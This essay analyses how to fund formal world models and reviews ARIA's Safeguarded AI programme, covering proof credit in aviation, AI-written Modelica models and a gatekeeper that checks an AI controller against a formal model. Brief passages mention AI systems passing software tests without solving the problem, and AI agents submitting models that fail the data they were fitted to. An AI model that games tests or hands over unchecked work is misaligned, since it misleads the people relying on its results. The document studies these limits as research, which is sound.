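The same device could help with a formal world model. No single price could cover the cost of the £10m model, even though all 200 organisations would buy it at £38,000. A funder could promise the builder £15,000 for every organisation that buys the model, as long as the price is no more than £38,000. If all 200 bought it, the builder would collect £10.6m and make a small profit, and the funder would pay £3m instead of £10m. If the builder expected only 50 customers, it would expect to collect just £2.65m, so it would not build the model and the funder would pay nothing.

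Each customer pays £38,000. Kremer and colleagues describe such copayments as a market test that stops donors from wasting money on a product that meets the technical standard but nobody needs.

### Credit for proofs in aviation

A regulator can create demand at even lower cost by letting a company use a formal proof in place of something more expensive. The clearest example is in aviation, where DO-178, the standard for aircraft software, requires so much checking that a project can spend seven times as much on verification as on the rest of development, according to Moy and Ledinot. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011) explains that the standard's 1992 version mentioned formal methods as a possible alternative but left it entirely to the applicant to persuade the authorities to accept them.

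DO-333, a supplement published in December 2011, lets companies replace some tests with formal verification and sets out what evidence they need. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, recognised it in *AC 20-115C* (2013). Companies still have to test the finished software and justify any assumption in a proof, such as the range of values a sensor can produce.

In 2001, before the rule was in place, a group at Airbus began moving formal verification out of research projects and into the teams that write aircraft software. An engineer writes in logic what a small piece of code must do, and a tool tries to prove that the code does it. With special permission from the authorities, these proofs replaced some of the testing for parts of the A380, A350 and A400M. Even with the extra checks that proofs require, the method took less effort than testing, largely because it made maintenance easier.

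DO-333 therefore helped a kind of user that already existed, and specialists from Airbus and Dassault took part in writing it. It is less clear whether it created many new users. NASA commissioned worked examples in 2012 because it expected companies and regulators to need more guidance, and in *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal method to a flight-guidance system. In the *Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods*, 18 of 31 respondents said that use had increased over five years, and the survey recommended certification credit and customer requirements to increase it further. But Chiari (2025) still describes scattered use and rather few success stories in the wider software industry.

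A similar rule could make a formal model of a power grid worth paying for year after year. Suppose an operator spends £20m a year on spare capacity, and the regulator lets it hold 5% less if it has a valid certificate. The operator then saves £1m a year for as long as the model stays up to date, so it has a reason to pay for the upkeep. But it also has a reason to prefer a model that makes the grid look safer than it is. A regulator can check the range of a sensor fairly easily, but an assumption about how a whole city will use electricity in a heatwave is much harder to check. A regulator that cannot check such assumptions should not allow the reduction.

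### Writing the specification first

Supporters of research grants reasonably reply that somebody has to specify a product before a government can buy it, subsidise its sales or give credit for it, and that in early research nobody knows enough to do that.

The successful examples support this, since each built on existing work. When donors made their pledge for pneumococcal vaccines, a vaccine against the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines for the strains in developing countries were in late-stage trials. Economists first proposed such commitments for more distant targets, such as a malaria vaccine. The British procurement scheme also began with technologies already past early research, according to Eastern Eye's *British AI start-ups are being offered a route into government*. The committee that wrote DO-333 could draw on years of practice at Airbus.

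A modelling language is particularly hard to specify. A funder could offer a prize for one in which a team can describe a certain electricity network and prove a certain property of it within an hour. The winning language could be useless for everything else. Adding more networks and a few hospitals to the test would help, but the funder would then be guessing what future users will want, which is the problem it hoped demand would solve.

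A finished model is easier to specify in a contract. The contract could require the model to predict the number of faults on three named networks over the following year to within 10%, and to come with a certificate that an independent checker accepts. Researchers could build the model however they liked. But the owners of the three networks would have to agree to share their records, so the funder would need at least three users before it could write the contract.

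Grants and users can also work together from an early stage. Much of the software behind the French aircraft proofs came from public research. Two state institutes, CEA and Inria, developed Frama-C, the platform that Dassault used. The aircraft makers supplied real code and a standard that they had to meet. Even so, ten years passed between Airbus's first efforts in 2001 and DO-333. Safeguarded AI, by comparison, will have run for about three and a half years when it ends in 2027.

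## The case that AI progress will supply the models anyway

Both the public-goods view and the missing-user view assume that a formal world model is expensive, but AI could change that. Suppose AI systems cut the cost of the £10m model to £50,000. Each of the 200 organisations values it at £100,000, so each would buy one without waiting for the others, and free riding would no longer matter. Even if all 200 commissioned separate versions, the total would still be £10m, and each organisation would have a model built to its own requirements.

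Falling costs are also a reason to wait. Suppose a model would cost £10m to build today, that cost halves every year, and the model would be worth £2m a year to its users over the next ten years. A funder that waits three years pays £1.25m, which saves £8.75m. The users lose £6m of benefits, so waiting leaves society £2.75m better off. A programme that takes three or four years may deliver a model that anyone could by then get for much less.

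### What Dalrymple expected "by default"

David Dalrymple, then director of Safeguarded AI, made a narrower version of this argument in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). He said every leading AI model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, were consistent with this. The programme had planned to pay a dedicated team to develop AI that could work with its tools. Dalrymple now thought such a team would add much less, because many of the capabilities would arrive soon "by default". ARIA dropped that part of the programme and moved the money to the tools.

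His forecast has held up well, at least for software. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

Dalrymple also argued that AI companies have a reason to get better at proofs even without a grant. They want difficult new tasks for training their systems, and a proof checker can mark the answers. An AI system can learn to pass a set of software tests without solving the problem, but cheating a proof checker is much harder because the proof has to cover every case.

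Dalrymple still saw a role for public funding. He wanted ARIA to build a broader set of tools that AI systems would use and extend. The stronger AI-supply view is that AI will produce the finished models too. That depends on whether AI can cheaply write a model, prove things about it and find out whether it is true. The METR trend that Dalrymple relied on measured software work, so it provides little evidence about whether AI can find out if a model is true.

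### Writing the model

AI systems can already write good models of simple machines. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models* (2026), Frochte and Schmidt tested 16 AI systems in the role of engineering suppliers. Each system got a short description of a device and some measurements, and had to build a model in Modelica, a standard language for modelling physical systems. Four of the devices were simulated: a mass on a spring, a sled, a motor with a flywheel and a battery-powered drive train. A model passed if it used only permitted components and its error in every experiment was at most about 1.4 times the measurement noise.

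Two of the 16 AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, passed on all four devices in every attempt. Seven never came close enough to the measurements to pass on any device. The other nine, including the two best, passed in 85 of 138 attempts.

In 40 of the 53 failures, the AI system submitted a model that did not fit even the data it had used for fitting, although checking this took a single division. In 23 of those 40 cases, the system noted a problem with the fit or the structure in its own report. Frochte and Schmidt then repeated some of the worst cases and stated the pass mark in the instructions. The systems passed in 13 of 24 attempts, compared with none of nine under the original instructions. A client who knows how much error is acceptable can therefore get a better model by stating that limit in the instructions.

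Models of people and organisations are harder to judge. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) asked five AI systems to turn written descriptions into formal games, which list the players, their possible actions and what happens next. For nine simple games, they compared the results with reference models. Of 135 AI-written models, 134 passed an automated check that the file ran and was internally consistent, but only 28 had exactly the same structure as the reference.

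A different structure is not always a mistake, since two people can reasonably model the same game in more or less detail, but some of the differences clearly were mistakes. The rules of one game allowed two levels of bid and prohibited inventing others, but Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four levels and 101 states. That model passed the mechanical check.

In more open-ended situations, such as sharing out scarce resources, four of the five systems tended to leave things out of their models instead. In one workplace scenario, changing only the country and community named in the description doubled one system's model from 8 states to 16. Djaffal and colleagues have not yet had people check whether the models capture the situations, so nobody knows how many of these differences matter.

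Claude Opus 5 had a perfect record on the four simulated devices but matched the reference game in only one of 27 attempts. The comparison is a little unfair, because Djaffal and colleagues turned off the systems' extended reasoning, while Frochte and Schmidt let them work at length with a simulator. But the simulator was useful only because there were measurements to compare its output with, and a description of a bidding game or a workplace dispute comes with none. Neither experiment covered biology, where measurements exist but are often slow and noisy.

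### Proving things about it

Neither group asked for proofs, but proofs are probably where AI will cut costs the most. A wrong proof does little harm, because the checker rejects it. If an AI system finds a valid certificate for a grid in only 1% of independent attempts, 1,000 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one, and the checker can discard the failures. Recent AI results in mathematics also support this view.

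The best evidence so far comes from software. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes VeriStruct, an AI system that verified nearly all the functions in 11 data-structure modules. Textbooks explain these standard structures in detail, so a model of a hospital would be a harder test.

Even when proofs are easy to produce, they are only as useful as their specifications. Lahiri gives the example of a program that should find the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification requiring every element of the answer to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong". But a program that always returns an empty list also meets it, because the specification doesn't require the answer to include all the common elements. The same could happen with the stress-level machine, since a machine that never runs would meet a limit on its chance of failure.

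An automated test caught the mistake by changing correct answers into wrong ones and checking whether the specification rejected them, but someone still has to supply the correct answers. Lahiri writes that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

AI can make the user's part of the job much quicker. A system called TiCoder looks for cases where different readings of a request would give different results, and prompts the user to choose the right one. For example, if the request is to find the numbers that two lists share, the user might have to choose whether a number that occurs twice in both lists should appear once or twice in the answer. In a small study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. A grid engineer could answer similar questions about faults in an afternoon, which would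 cost far less than the £200,000 pilot described earlier, but the engineer's employer would still have to think the work was worth the time.

Ammann likewise writes that as AI takes over the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully.

### Finding out whether it is true

A model can agree with all the available measurements and still be badly wrong. One of the AI-written models of the drive train matched the data almost perfectly, including data from five experiments that the AI system had not been given. In the model, the motor took in 32.9 kJ of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kJ of mechanical energy, which is impossible. The AI system had separately estimated two numbers that physics requires to be equal. Frochte and Schmidt caught the error by checking whether energy was conserved, which takes only a quick simulation.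 AI systems could easily run such checks themselves.

Other errors are much harder to find without testing physical equipment. Some AI-written models of the drive train attributed its energy losses to drag that grows with speed, and others to constant friction. Both explanations fitted the measurements to the agreed accuracy. In Frochte and Schmidt's simulations, the constant-friction model would have failed only under a load that nearly stopped the drive and raised the electric current about fourfold. To run that test on a real drive train, somebody would have to own one and be willing to risk damaging it.

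The experiment also included a real device, a magnetic switch, whose builder read seven of the AI-written models. Two of them behaved so similarly that the measurements could not distinguish them. The builder would have adapted one to a new version of the switch by changing the dimensions in it, but would have had to refit the other from scratch because its numbers did not correspond to parts of the device.

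Dalrymple has a good reply, at least for physical systems. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a Cognitive Revolution interview he gave after leaving ARIA, he argued that the best scientific theories are simple and that physicists have tested them far beyond the scales that matter for infrastructure. The laws in a grid model would therefore need little further validation. But in the drive train, the measurements did not settle which established law of friction applied to that machine. Dalrymple himself expected that thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists would have to audit the models, with help from AI.

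How much this weakens the AI-supply view depends on who pays for the measurements. Suppose £8m of the model's £10m cost goes on writing and proving, and £2m on measurements that all 200 organisations share. If AI cuts the £8m by 99%, the model costs £2.08m. That is still more than 20 times what it is worth to any one organisation, so none will buy it alone. With only 50 users, the model is worth £5m, which is half the original cost but more than twice the new one. In this case, AI strengthens the argument for public funding by making the model cheaper.

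Now suppose the £2m is for 200 separate sets of measurements, at £10,000 each. An organisation can pay £80,000 for its own AI-written model and £10,000 to measure its own network, and still gain £10,000 without a grant. The AI-supply view is therefore most convincing for site-specific models of frequent events and least convincing for models of rare faults, which AI cannot make happen sooner.

### Whether public money displaces private money

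If AI companies would have paid for the work anyway, a grant may replace their money, an effect economists call crowding out. Public research can also increase company spending, for instance by producing discoveries that companies then pay to develop.

*Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (David, Hall and Toole, 1999) reviewed 35 years of statistical studies of this question. The careful studies leaned towards public research increasing private research spending. However, the review stressed that this was a simple count of about thirty very different studies, and it called the findings overall "ambivalent". One difficulty is that governments and companies both like promising technologies, so their spending can rise together even if neither affects the other. Later research has more often found that subsidies stimulate private spending.

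Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen tried to avoid this difficulty in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019) by studying defence research. Military research budgets often change for political reasons largely unrelated to an industry's commercial prospects, so these changes work somewhat like an experiment. Using data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies, they estimated that a 10% increase in government-funded research raises privately funded research by roughly 5%.

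That average is little help in a field with almost no private spending. If the government spends £20m a year on research in an industry and companies spend £100m, an extra £2m of public money is a 10% increase and would bring in about £5m from companies. If companies spend only £1m, the same £2m would bring in about £50,000. If they spend nothing, the estimate doesn't apply. The companies in these studies also tended to have laboratories and customers already, which a company selling formal models to hospitals would probably lack.

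Direct crowding out should be rare because there is so little private money to displace. A grant can still displace private work indirectly. Few people know how to design a proof checker, and if ARIA hires them, companies may have to pay more or do without. A grant may also fund something that was coming anyway. If ARIA funds a tool for 2027 that an AI company would otherwise have released free in 2029, the grant's benefit is two extra years of use. If each year of use is worth £2m, that benefit is £4m, however many people use the tool after 2029.

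Public funders are most likely to pay for something that was coming anyway where AI companies already spend heavily, as they do on systems that write code and proofs. David and colleagues mention public projects that companies would have financed themselves because the benefits to them were so large and predictable. Measuring rare faults is a safer use of public money, because an AI company has little to gain from knowing how often an electricity network's transformers fail.

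## ARIA's modelling language, built before its users exist

ARIA has put most of Safeguarded AI's budget into tools for making formal world models. It announced £5.4m for theory in its April 2024 call for proposals and £14.2m for software and interfaces in its February 2025 call, and later added £18m from a cancelled machine-learning area. The total is £37.6m of the programme's £59m. ARIA began work on its modelling language before choosing any applications, so its Tooling area (TA1) is a good test of whether public money can produce a shared language without users to shape it.

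### A language for other modelling languages

Scientists and engineers already have many modelling notations. Differential equations describe quantities that change continuously, such as voltage. A Markov process, like the stress-level machine, jumps between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. A Petri net moves tokens between places. In a Petri net of an epidemic, one healthy and one infected person go into a transition and two infected people come out.

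ARIA's theory call lists 22 kinds of model and asks for a language that can represent "many, if not all" of them. Translating directly between every pair of kinds would take 22 × 21 / 2 = 231 translators, while a common language would need only 22, one for each kind.

In an earlier version of the programme thesis, Dalrymple calls such a language a meta-ontology. An ontology lists the kinds of thing in some part of the world, such as cables, transformers and substations, and how they relate. A meta-ontology is a framework for writing many ontologies. Differential equations are one example, since an engineer can use them to model a transformer and a biologist can use them to model a population of rabbits. Dalrymple didn't want ARIA to fix the list of things in advance, because the world is too complicated for anyone to complete such a list. Ammann is betting that category theory, the branch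 of mathematics that studies how structures combine, can connect the different notations.

Most of the 231 joins may be useless, though. If users need only ten of them, ten translators will probably cost less than a new language. Without users, ARIA has no good way to find out which ten, and this is partly why it aims to cover everything.

The language also has to handle more than a finite list of states. Dalrymple keeps only one condition, that the state space be σ-compact, which means that a sequence of compact pieces covers it. On a line, a compact piece can be a range that includes both its end points. The whole line qualifies because the ranges from -1 to 1, -2 to 2 and so on eventually reach every number. The temperature along a power cable also qualifies, even though it takes a separate number for every point, as long as there is some limit to how sharply it changes along the cable.

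ARIA wants models to include two kinds of uncertainty. Ordinary probability works for a power station that fails on one day in 100, but less well for a government's decision to order a lockdown, because nobody has a reliable figure for it. Economists call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. One way to represent it is a credal set, a collection of probability distributions any of which might be right. Suppose the risk of a blackout in a given week is 1 in 50,000 without a lockdown and 1 in 20,000 with one. A modeller who guesses that a lockdown has a 1% chance gets a risk of about 1 in 49,000. If the credal set instead allows any chance of a lockdown, the proof has to cover a risk of 1 in 20,000.

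This generality makes models harder to check. For a Markov process with finitely many states, a computer can work out the exact chance of reaching a bad one. For models that mix sudden switches with continuous change, no algorithm can decide in every case whether the system can reach a bad state at all. The theory call makes this tradeoff openly, putting short descriptions ahead of fast computation. Certificates can get round the problem if a person or an AI system can find one.

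### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's example of a specification limits the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the controller had done nothing. This differs from a limit on total harm. Suppose a modeller simulates 10,000 winters on a power grid. Blackouts occur in 10 winters without the controller and 6 with it, but only 4 of those 6 are among the original 10. The controller has therefore prevented six blackouts and caused two. A limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that it causes harm would rule it out, even though it makes the grid safer overall.

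A grid operator might reasonably find that too strict. Such a specification is also very hard to check against the real world. A trial on real grids could show that blackouts had fallen from 10 to 6, but not that two of the six were new, because each winter happens only once, with the controller or without it. The figure of two depends entirely on the model, which makes validating the model even more important.

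Certificates come in several kinds. The function V for the stress-level machine was a supermartingale, which puts an upper limit on the probability of failure, whereas a barrier function rules failure out completely. Suppose a cable starts at 60°C, fails at 90°C, and drifts towards 75°C under its heaviest permitted load. Let B be the temperature minus 80. B is negative at the start and positive at failure. Whenever B is zero the cable is cooling, so B never rises above zero and the cable never fails. ARIA wants one language that covers as many kinds of certificate as possible, so that an AI system can use whichever argument works.

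### Joining an epidemic to a power grid

The language includes so many notations so that modellers can join models from different fields. Dalrymple mentions one example in passing, a lockdown that changes the demand on a power grid.

The epidemic model tracks the number of infected people and whether a lockdown is in force. Infections grow by at most 5% a day outside a lockdown and shrink by at least 5% a day during one. The government starts a lockdown when infections reach 100,000 and ends it when they fall below 20,000. Factories close during a lockdown, which cuts electricity demand by a further 4% of its normal level each week. Infections can be at most 105,000 when a lockdown starts, so they fall below 20,000 within 33 days, in the fifth week. Demand therefore never drops by more than 20%.

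In the grid model, power stations can jointly produce 18 to 42 GW. They cannot go below 18 GW without shutting down equipment that keeps the grid steady. The two models share one variable, m, the fraction of normal demand that remains.

| Model | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | Infections grow by at most 5% a day, and shrink by at least 5% a day in lockdown | m is between 0.8 and 1 |
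| Grid | Demand is between 18 and 42 GW | Supply matches demand |

Computer scientists call this style of proof assume-guarantee reasoning. Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, work out the general conditions one must prove about a join. For the epidemic and grid models, there are three. The joined model's assumptions about the outside world must include the epidemic model's assumptions. The epidemic model's guarantee, together with the facts about the outside world, must imply the grid model's assumption. The two models' guarantees together must imply the joined model's guarantee.

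Suppose normal demand varies between 20 and 40 GW. The second condition then fails, because demand could fall to

0.8 × 20 = 16 GW

which is below the 18 GW that the grid's proof relies on. Both proofs are correct, but together they don't show that the grid is safe in a lockdown. The operator could add 2 GW of batteries to absorb the surplus and prove the grid safe down to 16 GW. Or it could look up what happened in past lockdowns. If demand never fell by more than 10%, it would stay at 18 GW or above and the join would hold.

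Joining the models also carries errors from one field into another. Suppose a new variant of the virus spreads so easily that infections shrink by only 3% a day in lockdown. A lockdown could then last 55 days, and electricity demand could fall by 32%, to 13.6 GW. A grid engineer who saw only the grid model would have no reason to consider the virus.

Blackouts might in turn make the epidemic worse, for instance by closing hospitals. Each proof then relies on the other, which looks circular. Capucci and Myers avoid the circularity by working forward in time. If both systems are in safe states today, their outputs satisfy each other's assumptions, so both will be in safe states tomorrow. The same argument applies to each following day.

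Their paper also covers Lyapunov functions, certificates that a system returns to normal after a disturbance. Let x be how far demand is from its forecast and y how far the grid's frequency is from its target, both in suitable units. An outside shock a pushes demand, and demand pushes frequency:

rate of change of x = -x + a

rate of change of y = -y + x/2

Separately, x² and y² each shrink unless something pushes them. For the joined system, a little algebra gives

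rate of change of (x² + y²) ≤ a² - ¾x² - y²

So the total shrinks whenever it is more than 4/3 of a², and a small shock can have only a small lasting effect. But if frequency responds four times as strongly to demand, with 2x in place of x/2, the same method gives a² + 3x² - y², which proves nothing. The joined system is still stable, but to prove it someone has to find a better certificate, such as 5x² + y². Joining two proofs is not always automatic, even when the rules for joining them are clear.

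Another problem is that risks add up when models are joined. If the epidemic model's guarantee has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and the grid has up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing even when its assumption holds, the lowest limit that can be guaranteed for the joined model is 11 in 10,000. The theory call's most ambitious goal is to combine models of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophe. With 1,000 parts that each have a limit of 1 in 10,000, the combined limit would be 10%, which is too high to be useful.

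It is also unclear who would commission the joined model. A health agency handles the epidemic and an operator runs the grid, but nobody is responsible for the connection between them. Supporters of public funding can argue that the state should pay for such work for this reason. But somebody first had to realise that lockdowns affect electricity demand and that the stations cannot go below 18 GW, and no modelling language supplies those facts.

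### A database that refuses unproved changes

Two people can each make a safe change to a joined model and break it between them. Suppose normal demand is 20 GW, the epidemic model guarantees that demand will fall by no more than 10%, and the grid can run at an output as low as 16 GW. An epidemiologist changes the 10% to 20%, which lowers the minimum demand from 18 GW to 16 GW. Meanwhile, a grid engineer retires some equipment, which raises the grid's minimum output to 18 GW. Either change would be safe alone, but together they allow demand to fall 2 GW below the grid's minimum output. Ordinary version-control software would merge the changes without reporting a conflict, because they are in different files.

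The database that Ammann plans for TA1.2 Infrastructure would catch this. It would store models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text, and accept some changes only with a proof that the required conditions still hold. In this case, it would identify the violated condition and leave the two people to resolve it. After a small correction to one model, it would recheck only what the change affects instead of repeating every proof. Each user or AI agent would work on its own copy and synchronise later, so many agents could try different proofs at once.

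Ammann writes that any theorem in the database would be true if the proof checker and its axioms are sound. This guarantee covers only theorems about the models, so if the epidemiologist types 10% when the real figure is 20%, the database will accept the wrong figure.

TA1.3 Interaction Paradigms is supposed to help people catch errors of that kind. Ammann wants software that draws out what experts know, moves between diagrams and text, and shows them hidden assumptions. In the lockdown example, it might show a grid engineer that the proof depends on demand staying above 18 GW and ask whether it would do so on a public holiday during a lockdown. This could be among the most valuable parts of the programme, and it most needs engineers to try it.

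So far, mostly other ARIA-funded teams have defined what counts as success. In the 2025 call, "users" means other teams on the programme. The infrastructure teams had to collect their requirements from the theory teams, and the interface teams depend on reviews from across the programme. ARIA judges theory teams partly by a confidential, twice-yearly survey of fellow grantees about whether others use the teams' work and how well the teams collaborate.

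These are sensible ways to get mathematicians to work together, but category theorists may love a tool that would baffle a grid engineer. ARIA took one early step to address this: after feedback on its first thesis, it moved its call for applications forward so that the teams that responded could influence the tools sooner.

### Papers, prototypes and pilots

ARIA's main theoretical output was supposed to be a single definition of the languages, about as long as a dissertation. In August 2026, sixteen months before the programme ends, ARIA's programme page still described this as the "intended output". The page listed 22 theory projects, seven of them closed. These closures may not be failures, since ARIA planned the theory work in two phases and expected some teams to change direction. The infrastructure teams were due to start in June 2025, so they have had to design software without a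 finished definition of the languages.

Capucci and Myers, who lead two of the theory projects, rigorously answer one of the programme's early questions, whether safety proofs for parts can be combined into a proof for the whole. They leave practical software for later, along with a fuller treatment of systems that involve chance. Mirco Giacobbe, who helped develop the betting monitor for the stress-level machine, leads another project, on supermartingale certificates.

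The most visible software is CatColab, a website where several people can build a model together. It comes from the Topos Institute, which specialises in category theory and has ARIA funding. A user chooses a "logic", such as Petri nets or diagrams of cause and effect, builds a model in it and then runs simulations or other analyses. Topos Institute's *CatColab* says the aim is to let anyone "from citizen to scientist" contribute what they know in a form they find comfortable.

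CatColab has improved quickly. In May 2025 it was still "early alpha" software (Topos Institute, *Growing the Topos tech team*, 2025). Version 0.4 added Petri nets, simulations that involve chance, and models built from other models (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.4*, 2026). The release's example uses a small predator-prey model twice, once for foxes and rabbits and once for rabbits and grass. The developers then merged 96 sets of changes in 97 days (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.5*, 2026). By June, users could join models in all its logics by sharing variables, and could write their own polynomial differential equations (Topos Institute, *CatColab v0.6*, 2026).

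Polynomial equations are enough for part of the lockdown example. They can describe the ordinary growth of an epidemic, and even the sines and cosines that engineers need for alternating current. But they cannot by themselves describe a lockdown that starts abruptly at 100,000 infections, because their solutions are always smooth. Topos leaves joining models from different logics to future versions, although that is the feature ARIA most needs. In July, Cuffaro (2026) was still asking in *More Flexible Interfaces for Specifying Simulations of Systems in CatColab* how to add other software for equations that describe change across space as well as time.

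Proofs have had less attention than simulations. CatColab can check whether a Petri net can reach certain states from a given start, which is a form of verification, but the main features of the January and June releases do not include a checker for barrier functions or supermartingales.

ARIA also deserves only part of the credit. Topos Institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) announced the first version in October 2024, four months before ARIA invited proposals for this kind of software. ARIA's money may well have improved CatColab and sped up its development, but Topos had evidently decided to build it anyway.

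Evidence of outside use is thin. In January 2026, fifteen months after the first release, Topos Institute wrote that CatColab was far enough along to start "serious conversations" with experts in other fields about their needs, and it was planning a workshop on global health. The mathematician John Baez had already mentioned CatColab in a discussion of public-health modelling (Baez (2025), in *ACT for Public Health*), but on a discussion server for category theorists. The January and June release notes describe new features but give no user numbers. Topos also sells consulting on CatColab, and a few paying clients would be better evidence of demand than many free accounts.

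The best sign of industrial interest comes from HASH, the software company that leads TA1.3. HASH's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) reports that the company is working with chemical and biopharmaceutical firms to test the programme's methods on supply chains and manufacturing. It doesn't name the firms or give results, and HASH has a commercial reason to sound optimistic. HASH also makes Petrinaut, a browser-based editor for Petri nets. CatColab can now import Petrinaut models, though Topos calls this experimental. CatColab stores documents using Automerge, from Ink & Switch, which ARIA also funds. The programme's tools are starting to work together, which is useful, but this mostly shows that ARIA's teams have become one another's users.

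### Who wanted relational databases

Ammann's comparison of the language with the relational model and SQL is worth taking seriously because it helps both sides of the argument.

Codd's 1970 paper came years before anyone could buy a relational database, so in that sense the theory did come before its users. But databases already had many users, whose programs depended on how the computer arranged the data. Reorganising the files could break those programs, and Codd's paper began with the need to protect users from this.

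Codd's employer, IBM, built a prototype called System R in the 1970s and designed SQL to go with it. Pratt & Whitney, which makes aircraft engines, began using System R in 1977, and IBM began selling its first SQL product in 1981. Customers with real data had therefore tried the system for several years before IBM sold it widely.

The National Science Foundation and military research offices provided the public money for Ingres, Berkeley's rival database. Its founders had originally raised money to build a geographic database for the university's economists, so even this academic project began with specific users in mind. The American government was also an early customer. The company that became Oracle released its first commercial database in 1979, and the Air Force and the CIA were among the first to use it.

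This history suggests that a public agency can usefully fund the theory and an open prototype. It is much weaker evidence that a language can succeed before anyone has the problem it solves. Storing records was a daily nuisance for companies in 1970, but few organisations have tried and failed to prove things about a joined model of an epidemic and a power grid.

Codd's idea was also simple. He put all data into tables and provided a small set of operations on them. ARIA, by contrast, is trying to build a language general enough to hold almost every existing notation. Eleven years passed between Codd's paper and IBM's first SQL product. At the same pace, a language that ARIA began in 2024 would reach the market in 2035, long after the programme has ended.

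### AI agents as the heaviest users

Ammann's answer to this, which was not available in 1970, is that she expects AI agents to be the heaviest users of the language. If she is right, ARIA may not need to persuade thousands of engineers to learn category theory.

AI agents could make a new language easier to adopt. If AI cut the cost of learning the language in the earlier example from £50,000 to £2,000, the subsidies needed to get adoption started would fall from £1.275m to £3,000. AI agents can also test the software continuously, report confusing error messages and find missing features. A funder would otherwise have to get this help from human users, particularly for the infrastructure.

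Agents will probably use whichever language works best for them, though, and that favours established languages. AI systems have already seen a great deal of Lean, a popular language for machine-checked proofs, and the models they wrote for Frochte and Schmidt were in Modelica. They have few examples of ARIA's language to learn from. ARIA originally planned to train AI systems to be fluent in it, but that training was part of the machine-learning work it cancelled. ARIA is now relying on general-purpose AI to learn the language from its manual, which it may be good enough to do.

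AI might also make a common language less necessary. If an AI system can write a translator between two notations in an afternoon, writing 231 of them is less daunting. But somebody would still have to know that each translation was correct, and a shared definition of what the notations mean would make it possible to check. The language could therefore be valuable even if almost nobody writes models in it directly, which is probably the best argument for continuing with it.

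Heavy use by AI agents does not necessarily reflect demand. An agent might query a grid model a million times a day to schedule power stations for an operator or to run a benchmark for a researcher, but only the operator has a grid to measure and could lose money if the model is wrong.

ARIA could test the more modest part of Ammann's claim before it has any customers. It could give the same AI system 100 modelling and proof tasks, once with ARIA's tools and once with Lean and Modelica, and compare how many it completes on the same budget. If the system does no better with ARIA's tools, AI agents have little reason to become their heaviest users. If it does much better, ARIA will have shown that the tools work but will still need to find someone who wants the models.

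## ARIA's search for applications and its change of course in 2025

ARIA planned from the start to look for users for its modelling language, although no one had yet asked for one. In the original thesis for Safeguarded AI, published in February 2024, Dalrymple listed three objections he expected from sceptics and assigned one to each technical area to disprove. Researchers working on tooling had to show that people can formally specify safety in the real world. Those working on machine learning had to show that an AI system with a safety proof could compete with one without. Those working on applications had to disprove the objection that even if such systems worked, "no one would really use them", because businesses would buy ordinary AI instead.

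Dalrymple's intended answer was an organisation that kept such a system running in its everyday operations. This target was demanding and well chosen, since an organisation that keeps maintaining a system evidently wants it.

The programme offered what Dalrymple called a gatekeeper. On a power grid, for example, an AI controller might decide every few minutes how much each power station should generate. The gatekeeper would check each decision against a formal model of the grid, and a simpler backup controller would take over whenever the check failed. Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with a demonstration, in at least one field, of a system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness and would be worth billions of pounds if fully deployed.

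Applications were originally last in line for funding, but Dalrymple soon moved them up to second, straight after theory.

### Problems with a lot of moving parts

Dalrymple set seven criteria for a suitable application. The problem should come in many sizes, so that a team could begin with a handful of power stations and work up to thousands of batteries and solar farms. It should be predictable in principle, and the data should be free of systemic bias unless the team had a plan for dealing with it. The obstacle to using AI in the field should be its unreliability. The potential benefits had to reach hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

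Another criterion was that an application already had a method to compare the new one with. This makes progress measurable, but the existing method is also a competitor. If an operator already schedules its network for £500m a year and a gatekeeper would cut that to £490m, the operator has to decide whether saving £10m a year is worth the trouble of replacing a method that works.

Dalrymple's remaining criterion was to avoid fields where scientists lack a solid understanding or measurements are hard to make, and to find ones where "there's just a lot of moving parts". This criterion may have mattered most. It sensibly kept the teams away from the hardest kind of validation, but it also steered ARIA towards problems whose main costs are modelling and computation, which AI is already reducing, and away from rare faults, where the case for public money is stronger.

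None of the seven criteria required that an organisation had agreed to try the result. The call for proposals partly made up for this by inviting applications from the end users of AI in safety-critical fields as well as from companies that wanted to develop products (ARIA, 2024). ARIA offered £5.4m for ten teams, about £540,000 each, and planned a second phase of £8.4m about a year later. Dalrymple expected to finish with two to four full teams, so each might have received between £2.1m and £4.2m.

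The first phase was mostly for finding out what customers needed. In its official notice of the competition, ARIA said that the application teams' specifications would also serve as benchmarks for the whole research programme. In GAO's sample of DARPA programmes, demand for the successful technologies was generally evident at the start, whereas ARIA was paying teams to find out whether demand existed.

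### Eighty interviews about drug supplies

The best-documented of the first teams is HASH, which also leads the work on interfaces. Its project, SAILS, focuses on the supply of medicines. According to ARIA's programme page, the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built a library and mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and picked out the most promising applications.

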